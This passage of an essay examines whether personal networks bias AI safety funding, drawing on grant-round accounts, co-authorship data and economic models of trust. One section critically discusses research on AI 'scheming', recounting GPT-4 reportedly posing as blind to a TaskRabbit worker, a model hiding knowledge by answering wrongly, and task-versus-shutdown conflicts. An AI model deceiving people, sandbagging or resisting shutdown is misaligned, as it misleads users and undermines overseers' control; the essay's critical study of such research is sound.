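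Insiders also disagree more than outsiders tend to assume. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024 about what they expected to happen, which work would reduce the risk most, and what mistakes the community was making. It asked them to answer from their own understanding rather than defer to others, and their answers varied widely. Still, anyone who counts as an AI safety expert has probably already accepted that advanced AI could be catastrophic, which is the assumption critics most want to question.

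### The chimpanzee comparison

Shared beliefs do most damage when they affect how researchers interpret evidence. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) argue that this may be happening in research on "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit by an AI system of goals its makers did not intend. They compare this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. Summerfield and most of the team worked at AISI, which takes AI risk seriously.

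The ape research seemed to succeed at first. Two psychologists raised a chimpanzee called Washoe almost as their own child, and she learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. Herb Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, then began working with a chimpanzee he named Nim Chimpsky, who he hoped would one day interpret for wild chimpanzees. When Terrace recorded the sessions and counted Nim's signs, he found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. Nim's longest "sentence", of 16 signs, was a repetitive demand for an orange. After Terrace published his results, funders abandoned the field.

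Summerfield and colleagues see similar conditions in AI safety. They write that most papers on scheming come from a small, overlapping set of authors in a "tight-knit community" that expects human-level AI soon. In their view, most of these people are sincerely worried, which makes them prone to over-interpret signs of rogue behaviour.

Critics also object to the methods. One complaint is that striking anecdotes spread more widely than the facts behind them. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had tried to hire a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, and had pretended to be blind. People who repeated the story often left out that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and had done the browsing for the model. Another complaint is that experiments lack proper controls. In one study, researchers told a model to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, and it did. This may show that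 models can hide what they know, but it also fits the more ordinary explanation that models follow instructions. Critics also suspect that much of the alarm comes from the cover story. A conflict between finishing a task and obeying an order to shut down sounds sinister, while a conflict over which of two desserts to recommend would not, even if the instructions conflicted in the same way.

These objections to method hold regardless of the authors' personal ties. The remark about a tight-knit community is much less well supported, because Summerfield and colleagues do not count the overlapping authors or compare them with those in another specialism. They also do not discuss who paid for the work. They praise the field for publishing its data and code, and insist that they are not dismissing the risk. Their objections concern the studies available in mid-2025.

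The ape story also gives reason for hope, because the person who exposed the error was an insider who had wanted the result to be true. He had a complete record, and the funders acted on what he found. So a community with strong shared assumptions can correct itself if somebody keeps good records and funders will stop paying for a line of work that fails. AI safety seems well placed on records, since outsiders can rerun an experiment when the code is public. It is harder to know whether its funders would respond as the ape researchers' funders did.

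### Ignored by the universities

Defenders of the network reply that AI safety researchers didn't choose to be isolated, and that critics can hardly blame the network for leaving out people who refused to join it. Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of language models, told Transformer that academics felt the suspicion one has of "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". Because of that suspicion, anyone who wanted to work on the problem had to find the few others who did.

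The reply has weakened over time. Saphra now calls safety a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments, and applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years. Some of the isolation is also voluntary. In 2023 David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, listed the reasons that safety researchers outside universities gave for not publishing in ordinary venues. Some said they were too busy or did not know how to write machine-learning papers, and another answer was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me." Even people who work on safety professionally must win the trust of existing members before they can join the Alignment Forum, a website for the field's research.

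Peer review has faults of its own. So many overworked reviewers now give the papers they review to ChatGPT that ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, has published a statement condemning the practice. Reviewers can also enforce an orthodoxy, as the critics' own experience illustrates. Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, who edited the issue of First Monday that carried the study by Ahmed and colleagues, told Hendrix that they put it together because papers about power in AI were struggling to get published. Earlier reviewers had complained that such papers were too negative about the community or generalised too much about it. So Burrell asked around for people with similar papers, found a willing journal, and had the contributors review one another's work. AI safety researchers went outside the existing venues for much the same reason. The critics too found their reviewers through a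 network, though none of this shows that Ahmed and colleagues are wrong.

### What looks promising

Some of what critics call bias is really a choice of subject. *What Is AI Safety?*, by the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), starts from a simple definition of AI safety as any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, which would include work on discriminatory hiring software. It points out that people in the field often talk as though the term covered only catastrophic risks from future systems. A funder who uses the narrower meaning never has to turn down a proposal about hiring software, because nobody thinks of sending one. But donors may choose to concentrate on catastrophes, just as a cancer charity doesn't have to fund heart research. The charge has more force when a funder's assumptions lead it to overlook work that would serve its own goal.

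The best evidence for this charge comes from inside an SFF grant round. In 2021 Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who openly and deeply disagreed with effective altruism (EA), was one of six recommenders who together allocated $9.6 million. SFF has no formal connection to EA, but in his later account of what the process rewarded, Mowshowitz reported that the other recommenders mostly thought in EA terms and that most of the money went to organisations whose applications had explicit EA branding.

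He listed ten things that would improve an applicant's chances, but stressed that these were not what he wished applicants would do. An organisation should apply at all, ask for a lot of money, and have a credible plan for spending it. Its work should fit a familiar story about doing good, and it should look competent and committed to the right causes. It should associate with insiders, but not so closely that they have to withdraw from the decision. It should also avoid obvious risks of harm, avoid connections that make people uncomfortable, and not get caught lying.

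Most funders reward competence and honesty, but rewarding a familiar story or ties to insiders is troubling. When a group promised to write AI policy papers, the recommenders shrugged and assumed this must do some good, while the value of stranger plans was less obvious to them. Insiders had three advantages: they knew that the fund existed and what it liked, the recommenders knew them or knew someone who did, and they made people comfortable. One applicant, Ought, was building research tools on top of GPT-3, an early language model. Mowshowitz, one of the recommenders, at first thought this would do more harm than good. He had never met the people involved, and much of the other recommenders' enthusiasm seemed to him to come from knowing them.

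Lack of time made this worse. Usually one recommender looked into an organisation, without spending many hours on it, and some organisations received six- or seven-figure grants on very little evidence. With so little time, recommenders relied on impressions they already had, which came from the network.

There are reasons not to make too much of the account. It is one participant's recollection of one round, and he had only praise for how the others behaved, given the outlook they began with. Money was also plentiful. He thought any recommender allocating the whole sum alone would have handed back a substantial part of it, so a grant to an insider probably did not take money from a deserving outsider. Grants also depended on each recommender's enthusiasm rather than a vote, so one person could back a project that the other five disliked. That rule protects unusual ideas if the panel includes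 people with unusual views. This panel had at least two sceptics, Mowshowitz and another recommender who shared many of his concerns. By his account, they changed some decisions but mostly failed to get their central points across.

A similar complaint concerns mechanistic interpretability, which examines a neural network's internal parts to work out how it produces its answers. Transformer reported that Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in the subject misguided and attributed it to "the sentiments of Anthropic leadership and associated grantmakers". University researchers in language processing complained that newcomers to the subject ignored mainstream conferences and kept reinventing existing methods. In a 2024 paper, Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe explained the subject's appeal to academics more cheerfully: "Students need advisors. Funders need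 grant recipients."

That joke suggests a rival explanation, that students wanted to work on interpretability and the money followed them. Hendrycks is also prominent in AI safety, so his criticism shows that some people in the field reject its fashions. In late 2025 Google DeepMind effectively pulled back from some of its interpretability work. So researchers in the field can change direction, though in this case the change came from a company, not from the grantmakers Hendrycks had blamed.

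### Counting co-authors

If assumptions divide people who worry about AI, the division should show in who writes papers with whom. Roytburg and Miller (2025) tried to measure it in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. From 102,329 papers at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, they kept those that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords and that a language model then judged relevant. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. They classed papers that matched only safety terms as pure safety, those that matched only ethics terms as pure ethics, and the rest as mixed, and they scored authors in the same way from their papers. They then linked co-authors among the 4,564 authors with two or more papers.

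Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1 per cent of co-authorship links joined two safety authors or two ethics authors. The share rose to 90.7 per cent when they removed the 400 best-connected authors. Only 16.9 per cent of pairs of a safety author and an ethics author were connected through five or fewer co-authorships, compared with 21.5 per cent when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random.

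The 83 per cent figure overstates the separation, because the labels and the links come from the same papers. Two people who write a safety paper together both get a safety score from it, so co-authors tend to end up with the same label whatever their other interests. An author whose papers are all pure safety can never share a paper with one whose papers are all pure ethics. Shuffling the labels removes both this built-in agreement and any real preference for co-authors in the same field, so it cannot show how much of the 83 per cent comes from preference. Also, 51 per cent of the authors in the network had a mixed score, which is hard to reconcile with two completely separate groups.

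Roytburg and Miller also emphasise that a tiny group connects the two communities. The best-connected 1 per cent of authors sit on 58 per cent of the shortest paths between the two, but the figure was 52.9 per cent with shuffled labels. Most of this concentration seems to come from a few people writing very many papers, which could happen in any field.

Among collaborations that involved an AI safety researcher, 73.5 per cent were with another safety researcher. AI ethics has its own conferences, departments and sources of money, and the figure for its researchers was almost as high, at 68.2 per cent. Researchers in most subjects write mainly with others in their field, so a high figure for AI safety is poor evidence against its funders in particular.

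The study contains no data on grants, so it cannot show that funding caused the separation. It also leaves out preprints, which are papers posted online before review. That probably makes AI safety look more integrated than it is, because the researchers Krueger described, who never submit to conferences, do not appear. Testing the effect of funding would require comparing researchers who won a grant from the network with similar applicants who narrowly missed one, to see whether the winners' circle of co-authors shrank afterwards.

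### Grantees as advisers

Funding becomes circular when the people who receive grants help to award the next ones. This does happen. Some MATS fellows, for example, work as junior grantmakers at Coefficient Giving. Three of the six recommenders in the 2021 SFF round made their names public: Mowshowitz, Oliver Habryka and Beth Barnes. Habryka leads Lightcone, which applied in that round, and Barnes later founded METR. Recommenders who had a conflict of interest with an organisation could not take part in discussing it or recommend funding for it.

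Some of this is unavoidable in a small specialism, where the people who know most about a line of research are those doing it. Public science agencies also often rely on past grantees as reviewers. A conflict-of-interest rule addresses recommenders favouring their own organisation, but not recommenders who honestly favour work like theirs. Mowshowitz also noticed that recommenders relied on earlier funders' decisions and organisations used past grants to win new ones, so a single judgement could count several times.

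Even a mild preference could matter a lot if it compounds. Suppose that half of all applicants share the funders' main assumption, and that grantmakers fund 30 per cent of those who share it and 20 per cent of those who don't. Then 60 per cent of the grantees will share it. If the next round's applicants are the students and colleagues of those grantees, in the same proportions, the share rises to 69 per cent in the second round, 77 per cent in the third and 88 per cent by the fifth, although the grantmakers' bias has not changed. If each round's applicants instead come from outside, half of them sceptical of the assumption, the share stays at 60 per cent.

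The strength of the charge depends a good deal on where applicants come from and what they believed before they arrived. The large number of applications to MATS suggests that many newcomers come from outside the network. It doesn't show whether their views differ, because they may have spent years on the field's forums before applying, like the student Ahmed and colleagues imagined. Ahmed also kept meeting people who wore effective altruist merchandise but said they liked the community without agreeing with all its ideas. A funder could find out how common such people are by asking all applicants, including those it turns down, what they believe when they apply and again two years later.

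## The view that the answer depends on the size of the field

Defenders and critics of networked funding may both be right about the same field at different times. When a few dozen people work on a problem, a grantmaker can know nearly all of them and should use that knowledge. When thousands work on it, the grantmaker still knows only a few hundred, and choosing mainly among those leaves out most of the field. On this view, funders should start with personal trust and switch to other methods later, though it is hard to tell when. Long before AI safety had funders, economists studied a similar problem in places where courts are weak and merchants must rely on family, friends and reputation to trade. Their work explains why relying on personal trust is easy at first and gets harder as the number of people grows, and why people may keep relying on it even then.

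### Two kinds of cost

Li (2003) asks in *Relation-based versus Rule-based Governance* why several East Asian economies grew rapidly for decades and then fell into the financial crisis of 1997. Li attributes both the growth and the crisis to how businesses there enforced their agreements. Most relied on personal ties, which Li calls relation-based governance. Under the alternative, rule-based governance, the state enforces published law impartially, so strangers can deal with each other.

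Rules cost a great deal to set up. A country needs legislators, courts and police, as well as accountants, auditors and rating agencies to establish the facts. Once these exist, enforcing one more contract between strangers costs almost nothing. Personal ties need hardly any preparation, but a business has to screen, test and monitor each new partner separately. Managers can't easily pass on what they have learned about a partner, so their own time limits how many partners they can handle. Partners also get harder to check as the business spreads, because people deal first with their brothers, then with cousins, then with classmates or people from their home town, and finally with strangers. The average cost of relying on ties therefore rises while the average cost of relying on rules falls, and Li calls the point where they cross the turning point. The curves in the paper are a sketch, with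 no numbers on them.

Personal ties have another advantage, which doesn't depend on the size of the field. Two partners can punish each other for anything they can both see, while a court can act only on what an outsider can verify. Similarly, a grantmaker who relies on personal ties can reject an applicant because a former colleague says the applicant never finishes anything, even though no appeals board could check the remark.

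For a research funder, the set-up costs would include written criteria, trained reviewers and conflict-of-interest rules, as well as journals and qualifications that let strangers prove their competence. The funder need not pay for all of these. Fast Grants, for example, relied on universities for much of its vetting. A young field that can use an older field's institutions should therefore reach its turning point sooner than one that has to build its own.

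### Where the costs cross

Invented figures make the argument easier to test. Suppose a funder's staff know 150 people in a field. Checking an applicant they know costs $500, and checking a stranger costs $5,000. A formal programme instead costs $400,000 a year to run, plus $1,500 for each applicant, known or not. Suppose also that the people the staff know apply first, and that both methods pick equally good projects.

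With 150 applicants, personal vetting costs $75,000 and the formal programme costs $625,000. Each further applicant is a stranger, who adds $5,000 to the cost of personal vetting and $1,500 to the cost of the programme. The gap shrinks by $3,500 with each one, and the two cost the same at about 307 applicants. If the staff know 300 people instead of 150, the two cost the same at 500 applicants.

| Applicants | Personal vetting, staff know 150 | Personal vetting, staff know 300 | Formal programme |
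|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | $75,000 | $75,000 | $625,000 |
| 307 | $860,000 | $185,000 | $860,500 |
| 500 | $1,825,000 | $1,150,000 | $1,150,000 |
| 1,000 | $4,325,000 | $3,650,000 | $1,900,000 |

A field with 400 applicants is therefore too big for one of these funders and comfortably small for the other. Whether a field has outgrown personal vetting depends on how many of its people the funders know, as well as on its size. The two methods cost the same at about two applicants per acquaintance when the staff know 150 people, but at about 1.7 when they know 300, because a larger field spreads the $400,000 over more applicants. Personal vetting can therefore become the more expensive method even if the funders' network grows in step with the field.

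Most networked funders would ignore nearly all strangers rather than spend $5,000 vetting each one, which keeps the vetting bill at $75,000 however large the field becomes. But if one stranger in twenty would have done $100,000 more good than whoever got the money instead, ignoring a stranger loses $5,000 on average. That equals the cost of checking one, so the crossing point is again 307. Unlike overspending on vetting, this loss doesn't appear in a funder's accounts, so the funder may pass the crossing point without noticing.

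The crossing point is very sensitive to the cost of checking a stranger, so the example can't show where it falls in any actual field. If checking a stranger cost $2,000, as in the earlier comparison of strangers and acquaintances, the costs would not cross until there were 1,250 applicants. Anything that makes strangers easier to judge, such as published work or public code, lets a funder keep vetting people individually as the field grows, though by then the funder is relying less on acquaintance.

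A funder could also call around to ask about the applicants it knows and run the programme only for strangers. In the example, this becomes cheaper than personal vetting alone at about 264 applicants, and it always costs $150,000 a year less than putting everyone through the programme. The drawback is that applicants with equally good ideas would face different tests, and those the funder knows would be judged by their friends.

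### When word stops travelling

Personal trust depends on reputation as well as knowledge. People behave well partly because those they hope to work with later will hear if they don't. Dixit (2003), in *Trade Expansion and Contract Enforcement*, worked out how large a trading world can become before that threat no longer deters bad behaviour.

In the model, traders sit around a circle, where distance can represent geography or social difference. Each trader deals with two partners in turn, picked at random but more likely to be near neighbours. Distant partners offer bigger gains. Either side can cheat. The victim complains, but the news is less likely to reach people farther away, and a cheat does worse with a later partner who has heard it. Traders weigh the gain from cheating now against the loss they expect later. They are honest with their neighbours, whose friends they will probably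 deal with later, and cheat beyond a certain distance.

If the circle is small enough, everyone is honest with everyone. When it grows past a critical size, the distance over which people deal honestly usually shrinks, so they cheat some people they would have treated honestly before. Dixit (2009), in *Governance Institutions and Economic Activity*, explains this with the example of a trader at the top of the circle dealing with someone at the very bottom. At the critical size, the trader is only just willing to be honest, because word of any cheating would reach the victim's neighbours on both sides. If extra people join at the bottom, a partner at the same distance as before has newcomers on one side, and the old neighbours beyond them may no longer hear the complaint. Cheating at that distance is now safer, so the trader cheats there and also cheats people slightly nearer.

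A cheat now also risks losing business with the newcomers, which works in the opposite direction. According to Dixit's (2007) lecture notes on the model, *Economic Governance 2*, the loss of information outweighs this effect at plausible values, unless news travels very well relative to the extra gains from distant trade.

Dixit then adds an outside enforcer, something like a court, whose cost rises with the size of the world. A small world doesn't need one, and in a very large world it may be worth the cost. Worlds of intermediate size do worst, because they are too large for reputation to work well and too small to justify paying for enforcement. Even a large world with good courts may be worse off than a small one whose members trusted each other. Dixit jokingly calls this an "anti-globalization theorem" in his notes.

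Grantees do the equivalent of cheating when they oversell a project or quietly abandon it. In a field of a hundred people, everybody would soon know. The private donors who funded projects without knowing the LTFF had rejected them were more like Dixit's distant traders, because by then there were too many funders for news to reach them all, and newcomers had no public record to consult.

Dixit's model compares worlds of different sizes but does not follow one world as it grows, a shortcoming he acknowledges. Kali's model comes closer to describing growth, because people in it become steadily more likely to deal with someone outside their own circle. Cooperation in his model can collapse if the economy passes a threshold before outside institutions exist to support it.

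Small groups can extend their limits by sharing information. Dixit's *Two-Tier Market Institutions* describes an arrangement in which a monitor in each local market watches for cheating and a small upper group of monitors passes the news between markets. Grantmakers who share their assessments already work a little like this. AI safety has few enough grantmakers that they could all know one another, even if the researchers could not. Regrantors could be the local monitors. But the arrangement also spreads mistakes, so if one grantmaker misjudges a researcher, every other funder may hear the same wrong judgement.

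*Social Distance and Self-Enforcing Exchange*, a paper in the *Journal of Legal Studies*, models how members of large and varied populations can trade honestly without a court by first sending signals that reduce the social distance between them. Its example is trade between groups in precolonial Africa. The model is a serious objection to the idea that trust has a natural size limit. In research funding, though, the signals could themselves cause insularity. Explicit EA branding on an SFF application in 2021 may have worked as such a signal. It took little effort, reassured the recommenders, and gave applicants a reason to sound like them.

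### How a habit outlives its use

Funders might keep relying on personal trust even after a field grows large enough for another method to cost less. Kranton (1996), in *Reciprocal Exchange*, shows why, with a model in which personal dealing makes the alternative worse. If funders switched as soon as another method cost less, the size of the field would be a minor practical matter.

In Kranton's model, people get what they need either through a long relationship with one partner, each supplying the other as needs arise, or by buying and selling for money among strangers. The market offers more variety, but finding someone with the right goods takes time. The more people pair off, the fewer buyers and sellers remain, and the longer the search takes. Losing a partner then becomes worse, so partners put more effort into keeping each other, and pairing off becomes even more attractive. Each new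 generation chooses whichever arrangement did better in the previous period, and eventually everyone chooses the same one. The outcome depends on how many people started out in each of the two arrangements, so a population can settle permanently on the worse one.

In Kranton's example, people in Cairo used connections to get jobs, credit and subsidised soap because it was hard to get anything without them. This was partly because so many others were using connections. The soap, for instance, had run out by the time a person without them reached the front of the queue. People who complained about the practice still expected relatives with access to scarce goods to help.

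Suppose a research field has 100 excellent people and 900 weak ones, and all the weak ones answer a funder's open call. If half the excellent people also apply and the rest go through friends, the funder reads 950 applications to find 50 good ones. At $1,500 per application, that is $28,500 per good applicant. If 90 of the excellent people go through friends, the funder reads 910 applications to find 10 good ones, at $136,500 each. The field is no worse than before, but the staff will reasonably conclude that open calls don't work. The excellent people, seeing that the call produces few grants, will reasonably conclude that they should go to more workshops.

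Something like this may explain Coefficient Giving's disappointment with its open call on AI governance. Suitable candidates may not have existed, or they may have learned that talking to a grantmaker worked better than filling in a form. An open call's poor results are weak evidence about the field if most good candidates can seek funding another way.

In Kranton's model, impersonal exchange can also displace personal exchange. The !Kung, a foraging people of the Kalahari, used to share meat and tools through long-standing exchanges. When the government of Botswana encouraged trade with them, they began to accumulate goods. They stopped building their huts to face one another and moved their hearths indoors, apparently so that neighbours couldn't see what each family had. John Yellen, who studied them, did not think that the farming they took up was more efficient than what they gave up.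 So a funder that introduces anonymous competition too early could lose something valuable, because researchers who can easily get impersonal money have less reason to be candid with a funder who knows them well.

The change from personal ties to formal rules can itself do harm. Li argues that newcomers weaken old ties before anyone has built the rules to replace them, which leaves a period when neither works. In Li's account of the Asian crisis, financial liberalisation loosened the old relationships between governments, banks and firms, while outsiders could not see the trouble until it was too late. Dixit's 2009 address adds that partly improving a weak formal system can make matters worse, because the system becomes a tolerable fallback for people who break faith with a partner. He also describes an Icelandic custom of sharing hay, which outlived its usefulness. It lasted more than a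 century and kept people on farms who could have done better by fishing.

A newcomer without connections has a further disadvantage in such a system. Li points out that honest, solvent firms tend to have found partners already, so a firm looking for one arouses suspicion. Funders who fear taking on other funders' rejects reason the same way. This reasoning is sound when a field is small and the network has had a chance to consider nearly everyone. It becomes unsound as the field grows, because most unconnected people are then unknown rather than rejected. A grantmaker who learned caution in the early years may keep treating "nobody I know has worked with this person" as a warning after it has stopped being one.

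### Dressmakers and Broadway

None of these models includes measurements. The sociologist Brian Uzzi measured business ties, though his question was how close they should be rather than how many a person can maintain. In *The Sources and Consequences of Embeddedness for the Economic Performance of Organizations* (1996), he studied New York's trade in better-quality dresses, in which manufacturers sent work out to small contractors. Union records showed how much work each of 479 contractors did for each manufacturer, and which contractors, about a quarter of the total, went out of business in 1991.

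Uzzi measured closeness by squaring the share of a contractor's work that went to each manufacturer and adding the squares. Managers had told him that concentrated business was a sign of a "special relationship". A contractor who worked for only one manufacturer scored 1, one who divided the work 40, 50 and 10 per cent among three scored 0.42, and one who spread it thinly among many scored close to zero. The predicted failure rate was 27 per cent for contractors with the loosest ties and 14 per cent for those with the closest.

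So the closer a contractor's own dealings were, the better it did. A mixture was better only in the relationships of the manufacturers it worked for. Contractors did best when those manufacturers had both close and distant relationships with their other contractors, and worse when the manufacturers kept everyone at a distance or dealt only with close partners. Together with membership of a group of firms linked by family, friendship or shared ownership, these effects gave predicted failure rates ranging from about 24 per cent for the riskiest contractors to about 7 per cent for the safest.

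Uzzi interviewed people at 23 firms to find out why. A factory that knew a manufacturer's style would notice that a rushed pattern was wrong and fix it, while a new factory would sew the mistake. Close partners also passed on news about what was selling. But if everyone deals only with close partners, they all end up with the same news. Uzzi (1997), in *Social Structure and Competition in Interfirm Networks*, likewise concludes that the benefits of closeness rise up to a threshold, beyond which closeness can cut firms off from outside information or leave them exposed to a sudden shock.

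In the dress trade, manufacturers most resemble funders because they hand out work and money. The comparison suggests that a researcher gains from a close relationship with a funder, provided that the funder isn't close to everybody it pays. Uzzi's interviews also weaken Li's assumption that knowledge of a partner can't be passed on. Uzzi found that most close ties began with a go-between whom both sides trusted, and that some of the trust carried over. If the same is true of grants, a friend of a friend is easier to check than a stranger, and a network can grow further than Li's curves imply.

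Uzzi had only one year of failures to study, and accepted that the figures alone couldn't show whether steady work kept firms open or manufacturers gave steady work to firms that already looked sound. The bigger problem for funders is that Uzzi counted a contractor as a success if it stayed open. A funder that kept mediocre grantees going out of friendship would do very well by that standard.

Bank lending is a closer parallel to research funding than dressmaking is. In *Embeddedness in the Making of Financial Capital*, Uzzi used national data on small businesses and found that firms with social ties to their lender paid lower interest rates. The firms that did best overall had a mixture of close and distant relationships with banks. The parallel is still imperfect, because a bank finds out within a few years whether the borrower has repaid.

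Uzzi and Spiro (2005), in *Collaboration and Creativity*, looked for a similar pattern in creative work. They mapped who had worked with whom on Broadway musicals from 1945 to 1989, a sample of 474 shows according to Dent the Future's *Want a Creative, Successful Team?*. They measured how closely the industry resembled a "small world", in which people form tight clusters of regular collaborators and a few of them link the clusters. As the resemblance grew, musicals did better with critics and at the box office up to a point, then did worse. Kellogg Insight's *Collaboration and Creativity*, an account from Uzzi's business school, calls the peak a "bliss point". Beyond it, the artists were too connected to produce much that was new.

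The finding fits the critics' picture of AI safety rather well and is suggestive evidence for it. But the measure describes all of Broadway at once and changes only from year to year, so the 474 shows provide at most 45 different measurements of the network. Much else about the theatre also changed over those 45 years.

Trade and theatre also give quicker and clearer feedback than research. A dress manufacturer could see the stitching, and decided at each new season's production run, four or five times a year, whether to stay with a contractor. A Broadway producer knew from the reviews and the box office whether a show had worked. A grantmaker may renew a project three times before anyone can tell whether the idea behind it was right. In Dixit's model, the victim of cheating always knows it and complains, but a funder who has paid for worthless research may never find out, and so can't warn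 other funders. The people the research was supposed to protect don't complain either.

Li sorts activities by who can observe them. Personal ties can enforce agreements about what both partners see, and courts can enforce agreements about what outsiders see as well, but neither can enforce agreements about what only the person doing the work can see. Much of the quality of research is visible only to the researcher, at least for some years. Even a friend may not be able to tell whether a researcher dropped an awkward result or stopped looking for one. A funder can then only pick people who would work honestly unsupervised, which leads back to Karnofsky's preference for those who share the funder's values, and to its dangers.

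It isn't clear whether these differences make the best level of closeness higher or lower. If quality is hard to see, private knowledge of a person's character is worth more, and a funder should stay close to grantees for longer than a dress manufacturer would. But slow results also let a group be wrong together for years. People damage their reputations by letting their colleagues down, but a researcher who is careful, generous and mistaken will have an excellent reputation. These studies support the idea that a network can become too closed, but they don't show how closed is too closed for a funder, and Broadway's bliss point can't be assumed to hold for alignment research.

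### The donor's problem

The discussion so far has assumed that the funder already has money and considered only how the funder comes to trust researchers. But before that, donors must trust the funder. In a 2026 conversation with Austin Chen of Manifund, Oliver Habryka argued that this trust runs out first. Habryka was planning a platform meant to let donors give with less trust, so he had an interest in the argument. Chen warns that an AI edited the transcript and sometimes distorted what the speakers meant.

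Habryka describes someone who has made a fortune and wants to give it away. They are busy, so they think of starting a foundation and hiring a person to run it. But they can't advertise for someone to control most of their wealth. Economists call this a principal–agent problem, in which one person acts for another who cannot easily check the work. A dishonest agent who took only 5 per cent would take many millions, and an honest one might still drift towards grants that sound good to a donor who thinks about them briefly. Donors also have no figures like an investor's returns by which to judge the work. So, Habryka says, they can rely only on someone with whom they already have a very strong relationship, and most new donors know hardly anyone suitable. He calls this the trust bottleneck.

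In the worked example, the funder's staff knew 150 people. A new donor may know two or three grantmakers and can't quickly learn to judge them. If a great deal of money arrives at once, as many in AI safety expect, the new donors may all turn to the same few advisers. Any blind spots those advisers share would then affect far more money. Habryka thought it plausible that available funding could grow a hundredfold in a year, to about $10 billion. Both speakers had the impression that many Anthropic employees meant to give mainly through Longview Philanthropy. Chen found this puzzling, while Habryka asked what else they were going to do.

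Habryka's argument applies best to whole fortunes. Some donors trusted the organisers of Fast Grants without speaking to them, probably because the founders had public reputations to lose. A donor can also start small. Dixit mentions models by the economist Joel Watson in which two parties build trust by raising the stakes after each success. That is a sensible way to test whether an adviser is honest and answers emails, but it is much less useful for testing judgement, because the donor has to decide about the next grants before knowing how well the first ones turned out.

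Habryka credits GiveWell, the charity evaluator that Karnofsky co-founded, with finding a better substitute. GiveWell published its reasoning in enough detail for a stranger to follow and dispute, and Habryka thinks this helped persuade Dustin Moskovitz to trust the same people with far more. In Li's terms, this was a fixed cost, since a published analysis takes the same work to write whether ten donors read it or ten thousand. Habryka complains that Coefficient Giving has largely given up the practice. A grantmaker that revived it could publish a budget or a theory of change, but not what a former supervisor said in confidence. A funder that wanted strangers to trust its grants would therefore have to justify them mostly with public evidence, and would make less use of the private knowledge that is supposed to make networked funding better.

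## Whether personal ties improve or bias the choice of research

Defenders and critics of networked funding agree that grantmakers favour people they know, but disagree about why. Karnofsky thought that his friends' ideas would include some of the best ones. If he was right, a grantmaker who backs a friend often knows something true that a stranger's proposal could not convey. Critics suspect that grantmakers accept weaker proposals from friends than from strangers, because they like the friend or like work that resembles their own, and so pass over better projects. Economists and other researchers have looked for both effects among medical reviewers, journal editors and venture capitalists.

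### Telling information from favour

The later success of funded projects can distinguish the two explanations, but the number of grants can't, because friends would win more grants under either one. If grantmakers know something useful about their friends, the friends' projects should do at least as well as the strangers' projects funded at the same time. If grantmakers lowered the bar for friends, some of the friends' projects should turn out worse.

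A funder's friends can outperform strangers on average even when the funder is biased toward friends. Suppose a funder backs 20 friends and 20 strangers. Fifteen of the friends earn 100 citations each and the other five earn 20 each, so the friends average 80. The strangers earn 60 each. If the best five strangers whom the funder rejected would have earned 50 each, funding them instead of the five weak friends would have produced 150 more citations. Researchers can detect this bias by comparing the weakest friends who were funded with the best strangers who were rejected, but only if they can follow the applicants who were turned away.

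Two other things can mislead people who study these ties. Grantmakers tend to come from strong institutions, so their friends may be better researchers than average for reasons unrelated to the friendship. The tie can also produce the success that a study later counts, for instance if members of a grantmaker's circle habitually cite each other.

### Reviewers who know the subject

The economist Danielle Li (not the Li who wrote about relation-based governance) came closest to solving these problems, in a study of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research. A draft of the study, *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (Li 2013), linked almost 100,000 grant applications to the committees that judged them. Each committee has 15 to 30 "permanent" members, who serve for four years, and 10 to 20 temporary ones. Up to three members read each application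 closely, and the whole committee then votes on the ones it has not already weeded out. The NIH funds applications in order of score until the money runs out, so a small change in a score can decide a grant.

Li counted a reviewer as related to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. Good scientists get cited more, so simply comparing applicants with and without related reviewers would have confused the effect of ties with the quality of the work. She instead compared applicants at the same meeting who had been cited by the same number of members but by different numbers of permanent members, who have more influence than temporary ones but similar scientific qualifications. For example, two permanent members and one temporary member might have cited one applicant, while one permanent and two temporary members had cited another. Both applicants'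 work has presumably impressed the committee about equally, so the main difference between them is how much influence their related reviewers have.

Li also measured the quality of applicants' work whether or not they won a grant. Scientists usually apply for these large grants when much of the work is already done, and they often publish it even if they lose. She matched the titles of applications to papers by the same applicant that came out too soon for the grant to have paid for them, and used citations to those papers as her measure of quality.

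Li found that NIH reviewers supported work in their own area more than its quality justified, but were also better at telling strong work from weak work in that area. Each additional related permanent member of the review committee raised an applicant's chance of funding by 3.1 per cent, about as much as a quarter of a standard deviation of extra quality would. This is less than one percentage point, because the NIH rejects more than 80 per cent of applicants. Favouritism explained only part of this advantage. The correlation Li used to measure how well reviewers recognised quality was more than 50 per cent higher for applicants with at least one related permanent member.

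Li then estimated what would happen if committees treated these applicants as though nobody influential knew their work. The committees would stop favouring them but would also lose what they knew about the work, and the quality of the research they funded would fall by 2 to 3 per cent. In the published version, *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017), she wrote that the benefits of expertise "weakly" outweigh the harm from bias. The earlier example of a funder who gave only to friends assumed a gain of a fifth, which Li's estimate suggests is optimistic, although the two measures are not the same.

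Her model of the committee also helps explain when a biased reviewer stops being useful. Suppose the quality of applications is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and a committee should fund anything above 70. A reviewer can see the exact quality of work in their own area, but is biased toward funding it by the equivalent of 10 points of quality, so they recommend everything above 60. The committee knows about the bias, but should still follow the advice because the recommended applications average 80. If the bias is 40 points, the reviewer recommends everything above 30, the average falls to 65, and the committee should ignore the recommendations. It then funds nothing in that area, because applications it knows nothing about average only 50. In this example, the committee should stop following the advice once the bias exceeds 30 points.

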